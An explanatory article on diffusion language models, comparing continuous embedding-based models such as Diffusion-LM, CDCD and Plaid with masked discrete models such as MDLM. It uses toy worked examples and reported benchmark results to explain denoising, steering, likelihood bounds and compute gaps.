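# Why diffusion language models moved from continuous embeddings to masked tokens

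## What are continuous and masked diffusion language models?

A diffusion language model writes text by starting from random noise or a row of blanks and refining the whole passage over many steps until it is readable. Most language models in everyday use, including those behind well-known chatbots, instead write one word after another from left to right.

*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides diffusion language models into two main families: continuous models, which refine lists of numbers that stand for words, and discrete models, which refine the words themselves. Masked diffusion, the most common discrete kind, refines text by filling in blanks.

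The first attempts at diffusion language models, in 2021, were discrete. Continuous models took over in 2022, nearly all new work after 2023 was discrete again, and continuous models came back in 2026. Sander Dieleman, who worked on two of the 2022 continuous models, calls the late-2023 shift back to discrete models "the continuous extinction" in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). The choice between the two families matters to anyone who wants to inspect or steer a model while it is still generating text, because it determines what a half-finished text consists of.

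### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of them. Neural networks compute with numbers, so the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes the aim of embeddings as placing words with similar meanings close together.

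At its output, the model has to turn numbers back into tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, to give probabilities that sum to one. Take a vocabulary of five words: the, cat, dog, sat, ran. (All numbers for this vocabulary, here and below, are invented.) After the word "the", a model might give "cat" a logit of 3, "dog" 2, "sat" and "ran" 1 each, and "the" 0. Softmax turns these into 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, as Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* points out, so adding 10 to all five logits would not change them.

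An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it uses these probabilities to write one token at a time. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. It draws "all", which means it chooses that one token from the distribution instead of averaging over the candidates. It then adds "all" to the text and uses the longer text to compute new probabilities for the next position. The chosen token stays in the text, and every later token depends on it.

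The probability of a whole sentence is then a simple product. For the toy vocabulary it might be:

p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat, given "the") × p(sat, given "the cat") = 0.90 × 0.59 × 0.70 ≈ 0.37

### Learning to undo corruption

Researchers adapted diffusion from image generation to text. A fixed forward process gradually corrupts clean data until nothing of the original remains, and a learned reverse process undoes the corruption step by step. Only the reverse process needs a neural network, called the denoiser, which predicts the clean passage from a corrupted one. Training examples are easy to make, since this only requires corrupting a clean sentence by a random amount and keeping the original as the answer.

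To generate new text, the model starts from a fully corrupted passage. At each step the denoiser predicts the clean passage, but the model moves only part of the way towards that prediction before running the denoiser again. The model's state is what it carries from one step to the next. Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) argue in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* that restoring a little information at a time is much easier than producing the whole passage in a single pass.

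Image diffusion models usually corrupt an image with Gaussian noise, adding a small random number from a bell curve to every pixel. This does not work directly on words, because a vocabulary contains nothing that is 30% of the way from "cat" to "sat". Researchers found two ways around this problem.

*Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) introduced D3PM, a framework that corrupts the tokens themselves by replacing each one with some probability at each forward step. It includes masked diffusion, where the replacement is always a special mask symbol, and uniform-state diffusion, where it is a random token from the vocabulary. A mask shows the denoiser which tokens were replaced, while a random replacement looks like any other token.

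*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun et al., 2022) keeps the Gaussian noise but adds it to token embeddings, which are already vectors. This is continuous diffusion. It needs an extra operation at the end, called rounding, to turn each predicted vector back into a token.

### One step on a three-word sentence

Suppose that each of the five words has an embedding of two numbers:

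| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| the | (0.0, 1.0) |
| cat | (1.0, 0.0) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) |
| sat | (−1.0, 0.0) |
| ran | (−0.8, −0.6) |

A continuous model is partway through writing a three-word sentence. Its state is three noisy vectors. The middle one is (0.4, 0.9), which on its own is closest to "the". But the denoiser uses all three vectors, and the first word is very probably "the" already, so it gives the middle word a probability of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog", 0.10 for "the" and almost nothing for the two verbs.

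The model now averages the embeddings with these probabilities as weights:

0.50 × (1.0, 0.0) + 0.40 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.10 × (0.0, 1.0) = (0.82, 0.34)

No word in the vocabulary has that vector. It is a blend of cat and dog with a little "the" mixed in. The next state combines the old noisy vector, this blend and some fresh noise. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, give the formula for the weights, which depend only on how noisy the state is before and after the step. If the clean signal's weight in the state rises from 0.6 to 0.8, their formula gives the old vector a weight of about 0.42 and the blend about 0.55:

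0.42 × (0.4, 0.9) + 0.55 × (0.82, 0.34) + (0.10, −0.30) = (0.72, 0.27)

The last term on the left is the fresh noise. The new vector happens to be slightly closer to "dog" than to "cat", although "cat" had the higher probability. The next step can still move it toward either word.

A masked model at a similar stage has a different sort of state: the □ □, where □ is the mask. Let its denoiser output exactly the same probabilities for the middle position, and 0.60 for "sat" and 0.40 for "ran" in the last. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the rule for one step of their model, MDLM. Write α for the share of tokens that should be visible at a given stage. A masked position then stays masked with probability

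(1 − α after the step) / (1 − α before the step)

and otherwise receives a word drawn from the denoiser's probabilities. Going from one third visible to two thirds, this comes to (1/3) / (2/3), or one half. The middle position therefore stays masked with probability 0.50, becomes "cat" with 0.25, "dog" with 0.20 and "the" with 0.05.

If the model draws "cat" for the middle position and leaves the last one masked, the next state is "the cat □". Each position in the state holds only a token or a mask, so the 0.40 probability for "dog" is lost. MDLM also copies visible tokens unchanged through every later step, so it cannot revise "cat". But the denoiser can now use "cat" to predict the verb.

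Within a single step, though, the model draws each position independently. Suppose that in the training text, cats only sit and dogs only run. If the model had revealed both blanks at once, it would have produced "the cat ran", which never appears in that text, with probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Revealing fewer words per step lowers that risk but requires more steps.

### Three questions to put to any model

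Both toy models computed the same probabilities for the middle word and then did different things with them. Three questions bring out where such models differ:

1. What does the denoiser output?
2. What state does the model pass to the next step?
3. When does it draw a word?

| Model | Denoiser output | State passed on | When it settles on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM (2022) | a vector at each position | noisy vectors | at the end, by rounding |
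| CDCD (2022), Plaid (2023) | a softmax at each position | noisy vectors | at the end |
| MDLM (2024), LLaDA (2025) | a softmax at each masked position | tokens and masks | whenever it reveals a position |
| Autoregressive model, for comparison | a softmax for the next position | the text so far | at every step |

A continuous diffusion model can still produce token probabilities, because "continuous" describes the state, not the denoiser's output. Diffusion-LM's denoiser predicts only a vector. But CDCD, the model of Dieleman and colleagues, computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary and applies softmax, just as an autoregressive model does. So does Plaid, which Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, built around the averaging step shown above. The denoiser in such models gives a probability for each token at each position, at every step,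 though the next state is still a noisy vector. According to Dieleman, most continuous models predict directly in the embedding space and turn the result into tokens only at the end, so each model has to be checked separately for token probabilities.

Computing a softmax partway through generation also doesn't commit the model to a token. CDCD "only commits to specific tokens at the very end". The paper presents this as an advantage, because a noisy vector can represent several candidate tokens at once, while a discrete state can represent only a particular token or the absence of one. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026), which adapts a trained masked model to work on noisy vectors, describes continuous denoising in the same way.

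Some techniques blur these distinctions. Diffusion-LM can optionally replace each prediction with the nearest word embedding at every step, so in a sense it picks words early, but it then adds noise to the result and can pick different words at the next step. A more common technique is self-conditioning, which gives the denoiser its own previous prediction as an extra input. In Plaid, that prediction is the averaged embedding, (0.82, 0.34) in the toy example, so the denoiser receives a noise-free average alongside the noisy state. Nearly all continuous language models use self-conditioning because it improves their text so much, though Dieleman says it is still unclear why it works so well for language.

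The form of the state also determines how one can steer the model. Vectors can shift slightly in any direction, which Li and colleagues used for classifier guidance. A second network scores the unfinished sample for a desired property, and the model nudges the vectors along the gradient of that score, the direction in which it rises fastest. Such small shifts are impossible with tokens, which can only be replaced by other tokens.

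### Perplexity, the likelihood bound and the compute gap

Researchers compare language models mostly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual tokens, so lower is better. The autoregressive toy model gave the words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.90, 0.59 and 0.70, so its perplexity is about 1.4. A model that spread its probability evenly over the five words would score 5, and one that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

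The exact probability a diffusion model assigns to a text usually can't be computed. A masked model can arrive at "the cat sat" by revealing the three words one at a time in six different orders, or by revealing two or three of them together, and the probability of the sentence is the sum over all these routes. A thousand-token text has too many routes to add up, and a continuous model has infinitely many noisy routes for a text of any length. Researchers instead compute a likelihood bound, a value that the true probability cannot fall below, so the perplexity they report is an upper bound. For example, Yang and colleagues list perplexities of 17.5 for an autoregressive model and 23.1 for MDLM on a collection of web text. The autoregressive figure is exact, but MDLM's true perplexity may be lower than 23.1 by an unknown amount.

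The bound is looser for some kinds of corruption than for others. For this reason, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing perplexities across diffusion families. It notes that uniform-state models have worse perplexity bounds than masked ones but can produce better text with improved sampling methods.

Some diffusion models do not readily yield a usable bound, so researchers often measure their generative perplexity instead, which is how predictable their samples are to a second, autoregressive model. The score depends partly on the second model's strengths and weaknesses. It can also be tuned through the diffusion model's sampling settings, which can trade variety for quality, so two papers that choose different settings may report a difference that has little to do with the models.

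The compute gap is how many times more training compute a model needs to match an autoregressive model's loss (by the usual convention, the logarithm of perplexity). Gulrajani and Hashimoto measured it for Plaid by training models of several sizes at each of a series of fixed compute budgets and keeping the lowest loss at each budget. They did the same for autoregressive models. Both kinds improved with compute at a similar rate, but Plaid needed 64 times as much to reach the same loss. Such comparisons are uneven because they set an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss against the autoregressive model's exact loss. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, which introduced LLaDA, and add that likelihood is a rather indirect guide to how well a model does on actual tasks.

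### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Multinomial Diffusion, D3PM (July), SUNDAE
- 2022: Diffusion-LM (May), DiffuSeq, SSD-LM, SED, CDCD
- 2023: Plaid (May), SEDD
- 2024: MDLM (June), MD4
- 2025: LLaDA (February), Gemini Diffusion (May), Duo, CADD, CCDD, CANDI
- 2026: Categorical Flow Maps, Flow Map Language Models, LangFlow (April), RePlaid (May), ELF, DSL-LLaDA (June), DiffusionGemma

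## How did Diffusion-LM and Plaid generate and steer text?

Li and colleagues built Diffusion-LM in 2022 to control what a language model writes without retraining it. Fine-tuning a model for every new requirement took a lot of compute, and models fine-tuned for different requirements are hard to combine. The alternative was to keep the language model fixed and steer it with a separate classifier. With autoregressive models, this had worked mainly for broad attributes such as sentiment or topic, but Li and colleagues wanted to specify the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

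Plaid followed a year later with the different aim of finding out how well a continuous model could predict text. CDCD, published between the two, replaced Diffusion-LM's predicted vectors with probabilities over the vocabulary. That change made it possible to steer Plaid without a separate classifier.

### Diffusion-LM step by step

Diffusion-LM was small even for its time, with 80 million parameters and passages of 64 tokens. Li and colleagues trained one version on 50,000 restaurant reviews and another on 98,000 five-sentence stories. One training step went like this:

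1. Look up the embedding of each token, a vector of 16 numbers for the reviews and 128 for the stories.
2. Pick one of 2,000 noise levels and mix each embedding with Gaussian noise: noisy vector = √ᾱ × embedding + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise. The number ᾱ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest.
3. Let the denoiser, a Transformer (the standard neural network for language) that sees all 64 noisy vectors at once, predict the clean vector at each position.
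4. Penalise the squared distance between prediction and embedding. Add a second penalty if a softmax over the vocabulary, computed from the clean vector, gives the right token a low probability.

The softmax in step 4 later does the rounding. It also keeps the embeddings distinct while they are trained together with the denoiser, as Li and colleagues did. If squared distance were the only penalty, the easiest solution would be to give every token the same embedding, which the denoiser could then predict perfectly. The second penalty rules this out because a softmax can't tell identical vectors apart. The learned embeddings worked better than fixed ones, whether random or taken from another model, and words with the same part of speech ended up near each other.

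To generate text, the model starts from 64 vectors of pure noise. At each step, it predicts the clean vectors, and the sampler mixes them with fresh noise at a slightly lower level than before. Finally, rounding converts each vector to its most probable token.

### Why the vectors did not settle on words

This procedure assumes that the last predicted vectors lie exactly on word embeddings. In practice they often did not. Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the first version of the denoiser, which predicted the slightly less noisy vector of the next step instead of the clean one. That target is itself noisy at nearly every level, so the network learned that the answer had to be a word only from the few levels near the end. Once the denoiser predicted the clean vector at every level, it quickly learned to predict word embeddings. Predicting the noise, the standard choice for images,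 worked with small embeddings but collapsed with larger ones.

The squared-error penalty contributes too. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, so while "cat" and "dog" are both plausible, the best prediction lies between their embeddings. This is fine early in denoising, but near the end, when only one word is still plausible, the network has to output that word's embedding exactly. To do that, it must store every embedding in its parameters to high precision, which Gulrajani and Hashimoto later considered a poor use of the network's capacity.

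To address this during generation, Li and colleagues used the clamping trick, which replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word embedding before adding the noise for the next step. The nearest word isn't always the most probable one. In the toy example above, the denoiser gave "cat" a probability of 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, and the average embedding was (0.82, 0.34). That point lies 0.38 from "cat" but only 0.26 from "dog", so clamping turns it into "dog", (0.8, 0.6). Diffusion-LM has only the vector, so it could not detect that "cat" was more probable.

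The choice is not final, however. If the next level weights the signal by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6, and the fresh noise happens to be (0.5, −0.5), the next state is

0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.94, 0.18)

which is closer to "cat" again. Li and colleagues suspected that clamping might do harm in the early steps, before the model has worked out which words to use, but found that applying it throughout cost little.

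Clamping did not work well in CDCD. When Dieleman and colleagues tried it, the samples became more predictable, partly because they became more repetitive. The logarithm of generative perplexity, for which lower is usually better, fell from 4.39 to 3.88. The entropy of the words, a measure of how varied they are, also fell, from 7.24 to 6.77, below the 7.18 of real text. The final CDCD left clamping out.

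### Steering with a classifier's gradient

Controlled generation adds an adjustment to every step. Let c be the requirement, for example a certain parse tree, and let x be the next noisy state. By Bayes' rule, the states that are both plausible and likely to satisfy c are the ones that score highly on two terms together:

λ × log p(x, given the current state) + log p(c, given x)

The first term comes from Diffusion-LM and the second from a classifier. The model's distribution for the next state is a bell curve centred on its own proposal, so the first term pulls x back towards that proposal and keeps the text fluent. The second pushes x towards the requirement, and λ sets the balance. Image models had used only the classifier term, but Li and colleagues found the fluency term essential for text. They took three gradient steps on x at each diffusion step and cut the number of diffusion steps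 from 2,000 to 200 to offset the extra computation.

In the toy example, the state after one step was (0.72, 0.27), slightly closer to "dog" than to "cat". Suppose the sentence must mention a cat, and the classifier's score rises fastest in the direction (0.5, −0.5). If we ignore the fluency term, an update with step size 0.2 moves the vector to (0.82, 0.17), which is closer to "cat". The denoiser receives the changed vector at its next step and can adjust the other words to fit.

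The classifier has to work on noisy vectors, so each kind of control needed a classifier trained on them, such as a parser for parse trees or a tagger for parts of speech. Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, an earlier method for autoregressive models that reweights next-token probabilities by a second network's estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet the requirement. They also compared it with GPT-2, an autoregressive model from OpenAI, fine-tuned separately for each task. Each method generated 50 samples for each of 200 targets per task. The scores are success rates out of 100, and the last column is for fine-tuned GPT-2 with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts during generation.

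| Requirement | Measure of success | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | exact match of the value | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Sequence of parts of speech | share of words that match | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Parse tree | overlap with the target tree (F1) | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| One phrase at a set position | share of exact matches | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
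| Length | within two words of the target | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The two tasks where FUDGE did worst both prescribe the structure of the whole sentence. FUDGE writes from left to right and cannot go back, so after one wrong word its second network gives every continuation a low score. Diffusion-LM adjusts all positions together, so it can compensate for an error. In one example from the paper, it wrote "family friendly Indian food", which was a word longer than the target phrase, but left out a conjunction so that the rest of the sentence still fitted the target syntax tree.

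Diffusion-LM's text was also more fluent than FUDGE's on four of the five tasks, as scored by a separate fine-tuned GPT-2. On the parse-tree task, Diffusion-LM scored 3.71 and FUDGE scored 3.39 (lower is better). The fine-tuned models with beam search were more fluent than Diffusion-LM on all five tasks.

Requirements can be combined by adding the classifiers' scores, with no further training. When text had to both express a given fact and match a given parse tree, Diffusion-LM met the first requirement 69.8% of the time and the second 74.8%. FUDGE's rates were 61.7% and 15.4%. Fine-tuning did well on single requirements, but a combination of two fine-tuned models matched the parse tree far less often, with rates of 61.7% and 29.2%. Diffusion-LM's text was less fluent than FUDGE's, scoring 5.92 against 3.52, where lower is better.

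These are large differences, but the sample texts printed for all five tasks are restaurant reviews, which follow a few stock patterns ("The Mill is a coffee shop ..."). *Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (Strudel, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) described Diffusion-LM's successes as limited to small datasets of very formatted text. The results show that gradients can make a continuous model follow a given sentence structure, but this remained untested on long, open-ended text.

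### What the control cost

Diffusion-LM predicted text much worse than an autoregressive model of similar size. On the reviews, the bound on its loss was 2.28 (a perplexity of 9.8), while the autoregressive model's loss was 1.77 (5.9). On the stories, the figures were 3.88 (48) and 3.05 (21).

Li and colleagues reported that more data and a bigger model partly closed the gap. They generated 8 million artificial stories as extra training data, and a diffusion model with 300 million parameters reduced the loss on the stories from 3.88 to 3.10. But the extra data also helped the autoregressive model. At 100 million parameters, the autoregressive model's loss fell from 3.05 to 2.41, while the diffusion model only reached 3.59, so the gap between them grew from 0.83 to 1.18.

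These figures also came from different models than the ones that did the steering. To get the best likelihoods, Li and colleagues replaced the embeddings with one-hot vectors, which are as long as the vocabulary and contain a single 1, with zeros elsewhere. They added a softmax at the output, trained with cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token) and dropped the rounding step. These changes didn't improve the generated text, so the paper describes them only in an appendix. CDCD and Plaid both later built on the softmax.

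Generation was also slow. At the full 2,000 steps, Diffusion-LM took about a minute to generate 50 passages of 64 tokens. Cutting this to 200 steps did not hurt the restaurant reviews, but it made the stories worse, and decoding was still about seven times slower than with an autoregressive model. Steering narrowed the gap, because FUDGE has to call its second network for many candidate words at each position. Generating 50 steered samples took about 80 seconds with Diffusion-LM and 50 seconds with FUDGE.

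### CDCD replaced the predicted vector with probabilities

In late 2022, Dieleman and colleagues proposed training a continuous denoiser almost exactly like an ordinary language model. Because a clean vector can only be one of the vocabulary's embeddings, the denoiser can output a softmax over the vocabulary and learn from cross-entropy. The sampler then averages the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, as in the toy example. A perfect squared-error denoiser would predict the same average, so in principle the change doesn't make predictions worse.

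CDCD adds no fresh noise while generating. Let t be the current noise level, measured as the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ the size of the step down to the next level. Each vector then moves by

(Δ / t) × (average embedding − noisy vector)

For example, going from noise level 10 to 9 moves every vector a tenth of the way towards the current average. The starting noise therefore fully determines the text. CDCD took 200 such steps, then ran the denoiser once more and chose the most probable token at each position.

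Cross-entropy creates the opposite problem with the embeddings. Noisy words are easier to tell apart when their embeddings are farther from each other, so training pushes the embeddings outwards without limit. Dieleman and colleagues solved this by rescaling every embedding to the same length, which let them train the whole model with a single loss.

They also had to decide how often to train at each noise level. The denoiser can identify the words easily when there is little noise and can do little more than guess frequent ones when there is a lot, so nearly everything worth learning is at the levels in between. Their method, called time warping, measures the loss at each noise level during training and then samples the levels so that the loss rises at a constant rate. It spaces the generation steps in the same way, so that each step resolves about the same amount of uncertainty. Using time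 warping in both training and generation lowered the logarithm of generative perplexity from 5.09 to 4.39, which halved the perplexity. Using it in training alone left the figure at 5.09.

Strudel and colleagues, whose team overlapped with this one, brought in a way of steering that needs no classifier, and CDCD used it as well. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

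guided prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

A value of s above 1 increases the prompt's influence. Dieleman and colleagues found that strong guidance lowered generative perplexity but filled the text with repeated phrases.

CDCD's quality is harder to judge. Dieleman and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version and compared it with an autoregressive model of the same architecture on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones (1 is best). At their best settings, CDCD scored 0.953 and the autoregressive model 0.940. The researchers asked readers to interpret these scores with care, partly because it was unclear whether MAUVE penalises repetition. In machine translation, CDCD scored between 3 and 7 points lower than autoregressive models on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Its translations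 often repeated or left out words, and those into German sometimes contained English.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto objected that in every CDCD result, the model either lost to the autoregressive baseline or was scored by a metric too coarse to distinguish the two. Other researchers could not easily settle the question because no code was public. Gulrajani and Hashimoto had to rebuild CDCD from its description, and so did *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early* (2023).

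### Self-conditioning

A plain diffusion model discards each prediction after using it to update its state. *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022) introduced self-conditioning, which lets the denoiser reuse its previous prediction at the next step. Most of the paper's experiments were on images, but it also included a model that generated image captions by representing each token as 15 bits and treating the bits as real numbers.

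Running the whole chain of steps to obtain a previous prediction would be impractical during training, so the denoiser makes at most two predictions per example. In about half of the examples, the extra input is all zeros and the denoiser predicts once. In the other half, it first predicts with zeros, then predicts again with that first prediction as the extra input. Only the second prediction is used for learning. Chen and colleagues report that this adds less than 25% to training time and almost nothing to generation time.

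Self-conditioning substantially improved CDCD's text, lowering the logarithm of its generative perplexity from 4.78 to 4.39 while hardly changing the variety of its words. It added 10 to 15% to training time. A CDCD model trained with self-conditioning but sampled without it scored 4.89, worse than a model that had never used it, which suggests that the denoiser had come to rely on its earlier predictions.

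Strudel and colleagues named two keys to making continuous text diffusion work, self-conditioning and small, fixed embeddings from a separately trained language model. They kept the embeddings fixed because they found that embeddings learned together with the denoiser were unstable and could reduce the variety of the text. This contradicts what Li and colleagues found for Diffusion-LM. Gulrajani and Hashimoto attributed the problems with learned embeddings to loss functions that did not give the embeddings a well-defined goal.

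### Plaid trained everything on the likelihood bound

For Plaid, Gulrajani and Hashimoto used the likelihood bound itself as the loss. Earlier continuous models had treated likelihood as a side issue, and no diffusion language model had yet achieved a respectable one on standard benchmarks. The bound has three parts:

loss ≤ leftover signal + cost of recovering the tokens + ½ × average of w(t) × (squared error at noise level t)

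The leftover signal measures how much of the text survives when it is fully noised. The loss for recovering the tokens is the negative log probability of the correct tokens, given the least noisy vectors. In the last part, the weight w(t) is the rate at which the signal-to-noise ratio falls as noise increases. This weight follows from the mathematics, whereas researchers had set the weights in earlier models by rules of thumb.

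Plaid thus returns to squared error, but its embeddings can't collapse. If all words had the same embedding, the second part of the bound would become very large, because the vectors wouldn't identify the tokens. Gulrajani and Hashimoto could therefore train the embeddings along with the rest of the model, without the constraints CDCD had needed.

They pointed out that embeddings have a larger role in a continuous diffusion model than in an autoregressive one, because they determine the order in which the text takes shape. Embeddings that are far apart become distinguishable while there is still a lot of noise, and close ones only when little is left. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" and "sat" are 2.0 apart and "cat" and "dog" only 0.63, so the model would settle on a noun before choosing which animal. Embeddings with few dimensions worked best, and Plaid's had 16.

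Plaid also learned its noise schedule. The likelihood bound depends only on the lowest and highest noise levels, so Gulrajani and Hashimoto trained those two to improve the bound. They trained the schedule between those levels to reduce the variance of the bound's estimates, which speeds up learning.

Plaid's denoiser outputs a softmax over the vocabulary and uses those probabilities to average the word embeddings, as in CDCD, so the network doesn't have to memorise exact vectors. Plaid also splits each logit into two parts. The first depends only on how close the noisy vector at that position is to the word's embedding, and can be calculated exactly with a formula. The network only has to learn the second, which depends on the surrounding positions. In the toy example, the noisy vector (0.4, 0.9) on its own favours "the", but the neighbouring "the" makes a noun more likely.

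Gulrajani and Hashimoto tested what each component contributed by removing one at a time from a small model with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings), keeping the training compute the same.

| Version | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Full Plaid | 3.89 |
| Full Plaid with half the compute | 4.01 |
| Without the closeness part of the logits | 3.95 |
| Without self-conditioning | 3.98 |
| Without the learned network in the token-recovery term | 4.03 |
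| Without the learned noise schedule | 4.17 |
| Without the softmax-weighted average | 4.25 |
| Without learned embeddings | 4.54 |
| CDCD, as rebuilt by Gulrajani and Hashimoto | 4.23 |

Learned embeddings mattered most. Removing them nearly doubled the perplexity bound, from 49 to 94, a far larger increase than halving the compute caused. Self-conditioning mattered less than CDCD's results might suggest, but CDCD evaluated generated text, while Plaid measured how well the model predicted real text. The comparison with CDCD is also a little unfair, since CDCD wasn't designed for likelihood and the rebuilt version probably differs from the original.

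Diffusion-LM had shown that a better likelihood does not guarantee better writing. Gulrajani and Hashimoto therefore trained three versions of Plaid on children's stories, one with the weights from the likelihood bound and two with rule-of-thumb weights, and had crowdworkers compare pairs of samples. The rule-of-thumb versions won 44.9% and 45.7% of the comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage for the likelihood version. Likelihood training therefore did not hurt the text, at least in this test.

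### Token guidance steered Plaid through its own probabilities

Diffusion-LM needed a new classifier for each kind of requirement. Plaid's denoiser already estimates, from a noisy state, how probable each token is at each position, and for requirements about tokens that is all a classifier has to do. Gulrajani and Hashimoto's token guidance takes the gradient of these probabilities with respect to the noisy vectors and pushes the vectors in that direction. They described several uses:

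- **Fixed text:** multiply the probabilities of the desired tokens at their positions. This makes the model continue a prompt or fill a gap, although its training included neither task.
- **A word anywhere:** add up the word's probability over all positions, and raise the sum.
- **Emphasis:** multiply one token's share of the gradient by a constant.
- **Negation:** raise 1 − p instead of p.

To test emphasis, they gave Plaid the opening "Let's talk about law and medicine" and put five times the usual weight on either "law" or "medicine". Plaid went on to a judge's dissent when "law" had the extra weight, and to the use of health data when "medicine" did. In another test, they asked for text that contained "Donald" but not "Trump", and the model wrote about a government official called Donald V. Davis.

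Token guidance depends on the softmax, so it would not have worked on Diffusion-LM's bare vectors. It is also narrower than Diffusion-LM's method, because it covers only requirements that can be written as a formula over token probabilities. No such formula is known for a parse tree, so steering toward one would still need a separate classifier.

The evidence that Plaid can be steered is thin. Gulrajani and Hashimoto printed hand-picked samples in the main text and random ones in the appendix, but reported no success rates. Diffusion-LM was scored on thousands of samples per task, but it was a tiny model writing about restaurants. Plaid wrote general web text at a much larger scale, but nobody had measured how well it could be controlled.

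### The 64-fold gap and Plaid 1B

The scaling experiment behind Plaid's 64-fold compute gap used training budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At each budget, Gulrajani and Hashimoto drew a parabola through the losses of the differently sized models and took its lowest point as the best achievable loss. They then fitted a power law to these best losses, for Plaid and for autoregressive models separately:

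best loss = a × computeᵇ

The exponent b came out almost the same for both. On a graph with logarithmic axes the two curves are parallel lines, so the horizontal distance between them, which is the compute gap, is constant. An autoregressive model trained with 10¹⁷ operations would need a Plaid trained with 6.4 × 10¹⁸ to match it. More compute would improve Plaid reliably, but there was no sign that it would ever catch up by scale alone. (A later study put the gap for masked models at about 16-fold.)

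For a given compute budget, Plaid did best with models that were a quarter of the size of the best autoregressive ones and trained for four times as long. Copying the autoregressive balance of model size and training time would have wasted some of the compute and made continuous diffusion look worse than it was.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto thought engineering could reduce the 64-fold gap, because theirs was the first attempt to train such models efficiently. Yang and colleagues continued that work in 2026 with RePlaid.

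They used the results of the scaling experiment to train Plaid 1B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 314 billion tokens of web text. This took 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment. Their target was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and which OpenAI released in 2019. They tested both models on six standard text collections that neither was specifically trained for, and recomputed GPT-2's scores under the same conditions as Plaid's. Lower scores are better on all six.

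| Text collection | Plaid 1B | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 345M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 74.33 | 87.97 | 64.92 |
| WikiText2 (perplexity) | 29.42 | 35.01 | 26.80 |
| WikiText103 (perplexity) | 28.28 | 35.92 | 26.13 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 77.64 | 87.85 | 67.34 |
| enwik8 (bits per character) | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.11 |

Plaid 1B beat the small GPT-2 on all six, which no diffusion language model had done before. But Plaid had ten times as many parameters, and the next larger GPT-2, about a quarter of Plaid's size, beat Plaid on all six.

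Generation was also slow. Plaid 1B took 4,096 steps to produce 1,024 tokens, or four passes over the whole text for every token. The samples were fluent and stayed on topic for several hundred words, but they did not always make sense. For example, one that Gulrajani and Hashimoto chose to show long-range coherence describes a Barcelona golf course with 6,486 holes, though they cut that part from the main text.

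## How does masked diffusion produce words?

Most later discrete models build on D3PM, which Austin and colleagues posted in July 2021, ten months before Diffusion-LM. D3PM predicted text poorly, and its training loss was complicated. By 2024, two groups had shown that with masking, the loss simplifies to a weighted loss for filling in the masked tokens.

### Masks and random replacements

D3PM describes corruption with a table that has one row per token. Each row lists the probabilities that its token turns into each token of the vocabulary in one step. In uniform-state diffusion, each row spreads a small probability β evenly over the vocabulary and leaves the rest on the token itself. In masked diffusion, all of β goes to the mask, and a mask always stays a mask. A uniform-state model therefore starts generating from random tokens instead of masks.

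The two kinds of corruption set the denoiser different tasks. Suppose that in the toy vocabulary, the surrounding words alone give the middle word a probability of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for "the". If the position holds a mask, these probabilities stand, because a mask is equally likely to hide any word. Now suppose that the corruption is uniform with half the tokens still untouched, and that the position holds "dog". An original "dog" would still appear as "dog" with probability 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, while any other word would have turned into "dog" with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives

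- dog: 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24
- cat: 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05
- the: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01

and dividing by the total of 0.30 gives 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. A uniform-state denoiser thus has to treat every word it sees as evidence that may be false. In return, the model can still change "dog" to "cat" at a later step.

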